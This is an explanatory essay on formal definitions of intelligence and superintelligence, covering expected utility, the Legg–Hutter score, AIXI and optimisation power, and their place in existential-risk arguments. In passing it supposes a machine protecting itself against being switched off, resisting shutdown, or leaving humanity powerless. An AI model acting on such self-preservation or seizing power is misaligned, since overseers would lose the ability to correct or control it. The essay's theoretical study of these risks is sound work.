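# Superintelligence as the limit of goal-directed optimisation, and its role in arguments for existential risk

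## What do "intelligence", "goal" and "superintelligence" mean in this debate?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all domains. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have written about it since the 1960s, mostly assuming it would be a machine, and many of them fear that it could cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently powerless. "Intelligence" has more than one technical meaning, but much of this literature treats it as the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals are. On this view, agents can be ranked by how effectively they achieve their goals, with superintelligence near the top, and the danger comes from a superintelligent machine whose goals conflict with human survival.

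### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with a final goal. Nick Bostrom uses tax returns as an example in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Hardly anybody wants to fill one out for its own sake, but failing to file causes trouble that interferes with many other things a person wants. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most people value their own survival for its own sake, whereas a machine might protect itself only because it cannot finish its task if somebody switches it off.

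Bostrom uses deliberately strange examples of machine goals because he thinks people too readily read human motives into machines. He imagines an AI whose sole final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible. An evolved social animal would be expected to feel hunger, fear injury and care about its reputation, but an artificial mind need not have any of these motives.

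The word "agent" implies just as little. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applies it in *If We Succeed* (2022) to anything that perceives and acts, including corporations and thermostats as well as people. In this usage, saying that a machine has a goal describes what it works towards and does not imply that it has feelings.

### Expected utility

Most agents have several goals at once and rarely know for certain what an action will lead to. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, handles both difficulties with numbers. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability:

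EU(A) = Σ P(o, if the agent does A) × U(o)

Here A is the action, o is an outcome, P is probability, U is utility, and the sum runs over all outcomes. A maximiser is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10.

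| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

She should take it. Now suppose that she minds rain less, so that the three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8. She still ranks them in the same order, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so she should leave it. The decision therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the decision, so the choice of unit and zero point doesn't matter.

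Expected utility theory takes an agent's utilities as given and specifies how to act on them, so it does not restrict what the agent may value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that preferences need not be selfish, and that a parent who would die to save a child can be maximising expected utility. The same is true of a paperclip maker.

### How AI took over this picture

According to Russell, the idea that we use reason to achieve our ends but not to choose them goes back to Aristotle's remark that "We deliberate not about ends, but about means." In the seventeenth century, the theologian Antoine Arnauld accounted for uncertainty by advising people to weigh the value of each outcome by its probability. Daniel Bernoulli then replaced money with utility as the measure of value, because the same sum can mean a great deal to a pauper and little to a rich man.

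In the twentieth century the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility theory its axioms. One of them, transitivity, requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. They proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms, we can view the agent as having a utility function and maximising its expected value. This result is about the pattern of the agent's preferences, so the agent need not contain a utility function anywhere in its workings.

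Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, doubted that the rule described anyone. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) he listed what it requires: a definite pay-off for every outcome, a complete ordering of those pay-offs, and a probability for each outcome. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. In his own model, known as satisficing, the chooser sets a standard and looks for an option that meets it, as when somebody selling a house decides to accept any offer above $15,000. This can greatly reduce the number of options to examine. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, and he found that a player who searches only for clearly winning positions could examine fewer than a hundred. A satisficing chooser does not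 need the best option, but still takes the goal as fixed and looks for means to it.

AI research and decision theory developed separately for years, partly because fully rational choice seemed too complex to compute. They had come together again by 2003, when the second edition of the standard AI textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, was published. Russell and Norvig distinguish attempts to imitate human thought or behaviour from attempts to meet an ideal of rationality, and they choose rational action as their subject. They define a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. They accept that perfect rationality is out of reach in complicated environments but use it as a starting point for analysis.

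Russell later called the resulting approach the "standard model" of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. A route planner searches for the sequence of steps to a destination that minimises a measure such as distance or time. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward over time, usually giving less weight to later rewards. On this view, a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives.

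Bostrom uses "intelligence" in the same sense, to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers take it to require more than this. Derek Parfit, for example, described a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday, which Parfit thought irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but notes that the man might still be excellent at planning and prediction, and so highly intelligent in the sense that matters for forecasting what he will do.

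### Definitions of superintelligence

The same writers mostly describe something else when they define superintelligence. The statistician I. J. Good gave the earliest of the well-known definitions in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He was comparing the machine with the best individual at each activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design still better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". The passage, which Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes at length, mentions the machine's conduct only in a proviso. The machine would be the last invention people need ever make if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but it would still be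 ultraintelligent if it were not.

The best-known definition of superintelligence is from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He tentatively defines an intellect as superintelligent if it far outperforms humans at cognitive work "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Müller and Cannon, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, 2021). He leaves open how anyone would build such an intellect and whether it would be conscious. He also doesn't specify whether "humans" means ordinary people or the most capable ones.

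The book then describes three forms. A speed superintelligence, as the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* summarises it, can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips "any current cognitive system", in wording the EA Forum takes from Bostrom. This is more demanding than a comparison with a single human mind, since a large company or a scientific community is arguably a cognitive system too. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, according to the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent".

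*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As a minimum, the paper suggests that an ASI should outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, a group roughly the size of a whole research field or a large corporation. The ASI should also finish in a tenth of the time or less.

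The imaginary experts may use only the technology of 2010 because, as Genewein and colleagues note, people could otherwise in principle match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer. They also considered but rejected a higher bar, on which a system counts as superintelligent once a large group of humans can add nothing to its performance. Under the definition they chose, champion programs for a single domain, such as the Go player AlphaGo, do not qualify. A system made of millions of cooperating copies could, so the definition does not distinguish between Bostrom's collective form and a single mind.

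| Term | What the machine has to beat | Breadth | Are goals part of the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (1965) | Any individual, however clever | All intellectual activities | No |
| Superintelligence (2014) | Humans, not further specified | Virtually all domains of interest | No |
| Speed form | A typical human mind, on time | Whatever that mind can do | No |
| Collective form | Any current cognitive system | Many very general domains | No |
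| Quality form | A human mind, on quality | Not specified | No |
| ASI (2026) | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | Virtually all tasks | No |
| Intelligence as instrumental reasoning (2012) | Nothing; it is a matter of degree | Any goal the agent has | Yes |

All the definitions of superintelligence in the table describe how much a system can do and how well. Bostrom's 2012 definition of intelligence describes how well an agent finds means to ends it already has. Müller and Cannon call the broad, human-like set of abilities "general intelligence" and the skill at reaching given ends "instrumental intelligence". They object that the usual argument for existential risk switches from one sense to the other.

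The two can differ in simple cases. A chess program has a great deal of instrumental intelligence for one goal but no breadth. Conversely, a system might meet DeepMind's standard by performing superbly on every task people set it, but we still wouldn't know whether it pursues any goal when nobody has set it a task. Bostrom acknowledged in 2012 that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain".

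The separation is imperfect, because performing well on a task means meeting some standard of success, which can also be described as achieving a goal. Genewein and colleagues make this connection. Their informal thresholds draw on the Legg–Hutter score, though they say that they do not apply it literally. The score is an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, achieves the highest possible score.

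Machine abilities are uneven, which complicates any definition of superintelligence that requires breadth. Russell rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence for this reason. Search engines, for example, have excellent memory but no ability to plan, and chess programs are the reverse. He concludes that AI will not overtake human intelligence at a single moment. Genewein and colleagues do place intelligence on a continuum, but they also expect real systems to have uneven abilities, and they consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI. A machine could therefore far exceed any human in most fields and still fall short of superintelligence because it is weak in a few.

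### Existential risk

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. An existential risk is both global and irreversible, unlike a thinning ozone layer, which affects everyone but is survivable, or a genocide, which is irreversible for its victims but local. In the definition quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, the bad outcome would destroy all "Earth-originating intelligent life" or do lasting and drastic damage to its potential.

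The second half of the definition covers disasters that people survive. A permanent worldwide totalitarian regime is the usual example, and a future in which machines keep humanity alive but powerless could be another. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, later specified "premature" extinction. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that such a qualification is necessary because humanity will eventually die out, if only when the universe runs down, and extinction as late as physics permits would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision.

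Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" is awkward in discussions of AI, because machines that replaced humanity would themselves be intelligent and come from Earth. Writers on AI usually use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. "Catastrophic risk" is a wider term that, as Müller and Cannon note, includes very large and lasting damage that does not end the human species.

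## How does defining intelligence as success at goals lead to an upper limit?

Most definitions of superintelligence set a minimum and leave open how far a machine could exceed it. Good, for instance, expected his ultraintelligent machine to design better machines, but his definition sets no limit on that improvement. An upper limit appears once somebody turns "the ability to achieve goals" into a number. The computer scientists Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter did this in the 2000s, and on their scale no agent can score higher than a hypothetical agent called AIXI. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different number, whose maximum depends on how many outcomes are possible.

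### What expert definitions have in common

Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure of intelligence that would apply to any machine. IQ was unsuitable because it scores a person relative to a population. A relative score works poorly for machines, since their population keeps changing and one machine might outperform another by many orders of magnitude. Legg and Hutter instead looked for common features in what experts had written about human intelligence. They outlined the approach in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005) and argued for it at length two years later.

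*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes ten definitions of intelligence, mostly by psychologists. W. V. Bingham defined it as the ability to solve new problems. David Wechsler, who designed widely used IQ tests, defined it as the ability to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. Robert Sternberg described it as "skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain in your life", which could be good grades for one person and success at basketball for another.

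Legg and Hutter find three features in these definitions. The individual interacts with something outside itself. It succeeds or profits, which implies that it has a goal. It also learns and adapts, which implies that it doesn't fully know its surroundings in advance. They summarise intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

The ten definitions agree partly because Legg and Hutter chose ones that they thought shared a similar perspective. Other experts define intelligence by listing abilities. Lewis Terman named abstract thinking, and a statement signed by 52 researchers lists several abilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter reply that their own definition already covers such abilities, because these are what allow people to achieve their goals. It measures success at goals without specifying what produces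 that success.

They concede that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without having any goal. They set this case aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequences.

### Agents, environments and rewards

In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history of the exchange. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. Legg and Hutter place no limits on how the agent works internally, so it could be a computer program or a person pressing keys.

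One of their examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses whether the toss will show zero, one or two heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time. A player who always guesses "one" therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, and a player who always guesses "two" earns 25 cents. A more capable player would also keep track of the results and change the guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

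The agent learns its goal through rewards. Legg and Hutter could not assume that every agent understands language, so they borrowed the method of animal trainers, who reward the behaviour they want. In a narrow sense the agent's goal never changes, because it always tries to collect as much reward as possible. But different environments reward different things, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle, so whoever specifies an environment also specifies a goal.

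The timing of rewards also matters. Suppose that one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer draws level at round 640 and leads from then on. Which agent is better depends on when we compare them, and Legg and Hutter didn't want their definition to depend on an arbitrary time limit. They therefore admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The rewards in each environment then determine how much early and late success count. The value V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, and lies between 0 and 1.

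### Weighting environments by simplicity

Legg and Hutter take the "wide range of environments" to be all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Games of chance qualify, because a program can calculate the odds even though it can't predict the outcome. There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have equal weight in an average.

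Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments and justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everybody continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but then gives 58. 10 is the correct answer on an intelligence test because the rule behind it is simpler. If simple environments carry more weight, agents that expect simple rules will do better on average.

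Kolmogorov complexity makes "simple" precise. The complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times, whereas a long irregular string usually can't be printed by a program much shorter than itself. The complexity K(μ) of an environment is the length of the shortest program that specifies it on a chosen reference machine. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit halves the weight.

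Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine a highly complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that does nothing would succeed in it.

The Legg–Hutter score of a policy, written with the Greek letter upsilon, combines these parts:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

To calculate an agent's score, we multiply its expected reward in each computable environment by that environment's weight and add up the results. No agent can score more than 1, because no expected reward exceeds 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1. The weights have this limit because Legg and Hutter use a type of machine on which no complete program is the beginning of another.

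### An example with three environments

Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits. Agent A does very well in the simplest and badly in the others. Agent B is mediocre in the simplest and excellent in the others.

| Complexity | Weight | A's reward | A's weighted reward | B's reward | B's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.2250 | 0.5 | 0.1250 |
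| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 0.9 | 0.0563 |
| 6 | 0.015625 | 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.9 | 0.0141 |
| Score | | | 0.239 | | 0.195 |

Agent A wins, although it is good at only one task. With equal weights, B would win with an average of 0.77 against A's 0.4. With the current weights, B would have to raise its reward in the simplest environment from 0.5 to above 0.675 to overtake A.

To score highly in the full sum, an agent needs to do well in most of the simple environments, and success in a complex one adds little. A high score is therefore not quite the same as breadth in the everyday sense, but most specialists are still at a disadvantage. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, but it can only play chess, and the rules of chess take a fairly long program to specify. Legg and Hutter conclude that its score would be very low, below that of a crude learning program that could never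 play decent chess but picks up simple patterns in many environments.

The score also measures how well an agent's choices would turn out on average, so a single lucky success barely raises it. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player keeps the note after a "yes" and loses it after a "no". By the thirteenth note a sensible player will be answering "yes" every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who answers "yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might answer "no" by luck and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the more intelligent answer, given what the player could know.

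### AIXI

Legg and Hutter compare a series of simple learners to show how an agent might raise its score. The most basic one keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. It takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. It can't learn to alternate between two buttons because its table doesn't connect an action with the previous one, but a learner whose table covers the last two turns can.

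Neither of them will climb a playground slide, except by accident. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each turn, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down earns sixteen times as much as resting would in the same turn. Over two turns, an agent that climbs and then slides collects more than five times as much as one that rests, so a learner that looks two turns ahead will climb.

AIXI, which Hutter devised before he and Legg defined their score, has unlimited memory and foresight. It begins by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each the prior weight 2^(−K(μ)), which favours simpler environments. After every observation it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses gain weight if they made the observation likely and drop to zero if they ruled it out. This method of prediction is known as Solomonoff induction. To choose an action,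 AIXI works through every possible future under every remaining hypothesis and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, which makes it an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is reward.

For example, a machine might have two buttons, and an agent can press one in each of two rounds. In the simpler of two possible environments, with complexity 2, the left button gives a reward of 0.5 and the right gives none. In the other, with complexity 4, the rewards are swapped. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. The environments have weights 0.25 and 0.0625, so the agent starts out 80 per cent confident that it is in the simpler one.

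| Policy | Reward in the simpler environment | Reward in the more complex one | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left first, then adapt | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.281 |
| Always left | 1.0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Right first, then adapt | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.188 |
| Always right | 0 | 1.0 | 0.063 |

An agent that reasons like AIXI presses the left button first. If that gives a reward, it presses the left button again. If not, it rules out the simpler hypothesis and switches to the right button. No other policy has a higher score, but in the more complex environment this one gets only half as much reward as a policy of always pressing the right button.

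AIXI is optimal in the same sense. Genewein and colleagues point out that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the simplicity weights, but that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. An agent built for one particular environment can beat AIXI there because it doesn't have to spend time learning which environment it is in.

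Early on, an action that reveals how the environment works can lead to more reward later. AIXI takes that future reward into account when it chooses actions, so it explores without a separate instruction to do so. Once it has learnt everything that would help it earn more, it stops exploring, even if much about the environment remains unknown. This differs from AI systems whose designers add a bonus for anything new.

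AIXI scores highest because of how Legg and Hutter built the scale. The score is the average reward under the simplicity weights, and AIXI is the agent that maximises average reward under those weights. They say they derived the score from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations. With other weights, a different agent would score highest. The proof that nothing scores higher than AIXI therefore can't show that the scale measures what we ordinarily mean by intelligence. Whether it does depends on the earlier steps from the expert definitions to the formula.

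### Universal AI as the end of a continuum

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper that Legg and Hutter helped write, places human-level AGI and ASI on a continuum of intelligence. ASI lies well beyond human-level AGI, and the theoretical limit is "Universal AI", which the paper identifies with AIXI. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approach the limit from below.

Genewein and colleagues want an upper bound because the alternative is to extrapolate from present systems, and ASI may be very different from what such trends suggest. The bound limits, for example, how quickly any machine could learn from its observations, because no predictor makes fewer mistakes than Solomonoff induction on average over all computable environments. Even the most intelligent possible agent has to see some evidence before it can tell which of two environments it is in, as in the two-button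 game.

AIXI is a method of learning, so its counterpart among current systems is the design and training procedure of a language model. A trained model has already learned from an enormous amount of data, so a fair comparison would give AIXI the same data. Even then, a more specialised method might do better on a particular set of tests. AIXI is certain to do better only once the tests are broad enough, and that could require a far broader range of tests than people care about.

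One could respond by scoring agents only on tasks that interest people now or will in the future. Genewein and colleagues consider this but note that excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. They find it less damaging to keep every task and give more weight to the ones that interest people.

Genewein and colleagues also outline how present methods might lead towards the limit. Training a language model to predict text is similar to training it to compress text, because a system that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits. A very large model could therefore roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, and developers could add search and planning to obtain a general agent. Genewein and colleagues think this gives some support to the view that current methods can go a long way, but they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". Algorithms that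 provably approach AIXI as they receive more computing power already exist, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains in intelligence. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a modern engine.

The continuum has a precise upper end, but nobody knows where people are on it. Legg and Hutter expect humans to do well in extremely simple environments. They are unsure about more complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might do nearly as well as people there. Without a human score, we can't say how far we are from the limit. Even if we had one, a gap in scores wouldn't translate directly into a gap in practical power, since most of the environments in the sum have nothing to do with our world.

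### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky measures success by how hard it would be to match by chance. His example in *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms would produce a vehicle, and most of the possible vehicles would be worse than the Corolla. Better cars are possible, so the Corolla is not optimal, but its designers still had to find one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that are at least as good.

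To calculate optimisation power, we list the possible outcomes and rank them by the agent's preferences. We then count how many are at least as good, by that ranking, as the outcome the agent achieved. If all outcomes are equally likely by chance, the formula is:

optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good)

The result is in bits. An outcome in the top 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and each further bit halves the size of the target. The upper limit depends on the number of possible outcomes. If there are 2²⁰ of them, or about a million, the best outcome scores 20 bits. Doubling the number of outcomes raises the limit by one bit.

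Yudkowsky measures success by how rare an outcome is in the agent's own ranking, rather than by the utility the agent obtains. He explains in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that utility would not allow comparisons between agents with different utility functions. Utilities have no fixed unit, so if one agent obtains 50 and another obtains 80, we can't tell which did better. Rarity can be compared because a one-in-a-thousand success is equally rare whichever agent's ranking is used.

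However, an outcome's rarity differs from the difficulty of achieving it. A reader of the same essay asked Yudkowsky to compare two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits have to be the same. Only two outputs satisfy this, all zeros and all ones, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits have to form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Far more outputs satisfy this, so success is worth fewer bits. Yet writing a good song is much harder than the first task, which a few lines of code can solve. Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy only because we immediately see a short solution, and that it would be the harder one for somebody who had to try outputs at random and learned only whether each one succeeded.

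Luck also complicates the measure, because a person who wins a lottery with 16 million tickets has hit a target of about 24 bits without any skill. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) suggests a version that judges plans instead of outcomes, by how few of the possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. Buying the winning ticket would then get no special credit, since any other ticket would have been just as good a plan.

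Another reader objected that wealth and power also allow people to achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky agrees that optimisation power alone is not intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes specialists such as Deep Blue. "Efficient" means the agent doesn't need vast resources. He contrasts this with natural selection, which has produced butterflies that no engineer can build, but took billions of years and an ecosystem of millions of species to do it.

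MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) adopts this as a working definition, roughly optimisation power divided by the resources used. MIRI uses "optimization power" more loosely than Yudkowsky does, to mean the ability that Legg and Hutter describe. Yudkowsky admitted that the division was "handwaving". If one mind achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion calculations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, the ratio is the same, but he thinks the second mind may well be better designed.

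Legg and Hutter reject including efficiency in the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. AIXI is the most intelligent agent by the Legg–Hutter score because the score ignores how much computation an agent uses. If we divided success by the computation used, AIXI would no longer be the upper limit, since no finite amount of computation is enough to run it.

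### Why neither measure assesses the goal

Both measures need a goal to calculate a score, and neither includes a test of whether the goal is good. Suppose a factory has 1,024 possible settings, each producing a different number of paperclips. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible exerts 10 bits of optimisation power if it finds the setting that makes the most. An agent that wants as few as possible exerts the same amount if it finds the setting that makes the fewest. But if the second agent ends up with the most, it scores 0 bits, because by its own ranking all 1,024 outcomes are at least as good as that one.

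Yudkowsky requires preferences to be transitive. If they run in a circle, we can't rank the outcomes, and he doesn't call the process optimisation. This requirement excludes some patterns of preference but no particular aim. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of proposed measures, likewise starts by assuming that we have the preferences and a default probability for each outcome.

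An observer often has to guess the preferences, and a careless guess makes the measure worthless. Any sequence of thirty coin tosses would be a 30-bit success for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. To guard against this, Yudkowsky proposes inferring preferences from part of the evidence, favouring simple ones, and testing whether they predict the rest. Someone who plays against Deep Blue can't foresee its moves but can predict that it will win, so it is useful to think of Deep Blue as trying to win. The same test would apply to a machine trying to do harm.

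In the Legg–Hutter score, each environment includes its own goal. One environment might be a simulated hospital in which the reward rises with the number of patients cured, and another might be a copy in which the reward falls with every cure. The copy's program needs only a short extra instruction to reverse the reward, so the copy is also included in the sum, with a somewhat lower weight. An agent improves its score by curing patients in the original and leaving them ill in the copy. AIXI would do each once it had worked out which behaviour earned the reward.

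Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is odd to make reward part of the environment, since the universe has no built-in rewards for particular agents, and human pain and pleasure arise inside us. They write that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent. They do not want to give the agent complete control over its own reward, because a perfect agent could then always give itself the maximum. For their purposes, it is enough to treat the goal system as part of the environment.

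People can still build their own concerns into a measure of this kind. MIRI suggests that a more precise definition could give extra weight to the preferences and environments that matter to us, so that skill at science would count for more than skill at abstract art. The resulting score would measure how good an agent is at the things we chose, but it wouldn't predict which of them the agent will pursue.

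The two measures also treat goals differently, which matters for arguments about existential risk. Optimisation power describes success at one set of preferences, whereas the Legg–Hutter score is an average over an infinite range of goals. An agent with a very high Legg–Hutter score could learn to earn almost any reward, but we can't infer from the score what it would do, if anything, when nothing supplied a reward. Bostrom's paperclip maker has broad ability and a single final goal of its own. The Legg–Hutter score would reflect that ability, but the orthogonality thesis, which holds that such ability can exist alongside more or less any final goal, needs a separate argument.

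## Is that limit well defined, and does it describe any machine that could be built?

AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, but no computer can run it. Its definition also depends on the reference machine, the computer used to measure how simple an environment is. And AIXI is not part of the world it models, so it is an awkward model for a machine that resists shutdown.

### Approaching AIXI from below

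An environment's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. To confirm that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one. We can't always do this by running them, because some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of those. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore uncomputable, and so are the Legg–Hutter score and AIXI, which depend on it.

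We can still approximate some uncomputable quantities. A program can print guesses that eventually settle close to the right answer, although we never learn whether they have settled. Computer scientists call such quantities limit computable. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), the computer scientist Jan Leike and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, prove that AIXI is not limit computable. They think any ideal of a perfect agent should be, since otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

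Leike and Hutter give two reasons why AIXI is not limit computable. If two actions have the same expected reward, AIXI may take either, but no finite calculation can confirm the tie. The usual formula for expected reward also counts only futures in which the agent survives forever, which makes it even harder to compute. They remove both obstacles by accepting any action within a small margin of the best and by using a different formula. The resulting agent is limit computable, so real systems can approach a nearly optimal version of AIXI, though not AIXI itself.

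Even this takes an enormous amount of computation by brute force. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and the environment has ten possible responses. Each turn multiplies the number of possible futures by 20, so there are 8,000 over three turns and about 10²⁶ over twenty. The agent has to repeat this work for every program it considers as a hypothesis about its environment. Allowing programs one bit longer roughly doubles the number of hypotheses, but each new one has only half the weight of a program one bit shorter.

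In principle, an ordinary program could still score almost as well as AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for a version of the score in which distant rewards count for very little. The program could follow a finite table of AIXI's actions for the early turns and then do anything. Such a table exists mathematically, but to compile it we would first have to know what AIXI would do.

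### The choice of reference machine

Program lengths differ between computers, just as they differ between programming languages. A computer with a built-in command for chess could specify the game in a few bits. This matters little for Kolmogorov complexity, because any universal computer can run another's programs through an interpreter, so changing the reference machine adds at most the length of the interpreter. For Solomonoff induction, the method by which AIXI learns, changing the machine likewise adds only a limited number of mistakes, however long the sequence.

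An agent's score has no such guarantee. In the earlier example, the three environments had complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits, and agent A scored 0.239 to agent B's 0.195. On another reference machine, the complexities of the same environments might be 6, 4 and 2 bits.

| Environment | New complexity | Weight | A's reward | A's weighted reward | B's reward | B's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
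| First | 6 | 0.015625 | 0.9 | 0.0141 | 0.5 | 0.0078 |
| Second | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 0.9 | 0.0563 |
| Third | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.0250 | 0.9 | 0.2250 |
| Score | | | | 0.052 | | 0.289 |

B now wins easily, although neither agent has changed. This reversal needed a change of only four bits in two of the complexities. Each bit doubles or halves a weight, so even a very short interpreter of 100 bits could allow a weight to change by a factor of about 10³⁰.

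Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as people chose among simple machines. Leike and Hutter show that the effect can be large without that restriction.

Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has a very short program and therefore a large weight. An AIXI that uses this machine can't find out whether it is in this environment or a normal one without departing from the policy, because until then both produce the same observations. They call this weighting a dogmatic prior.

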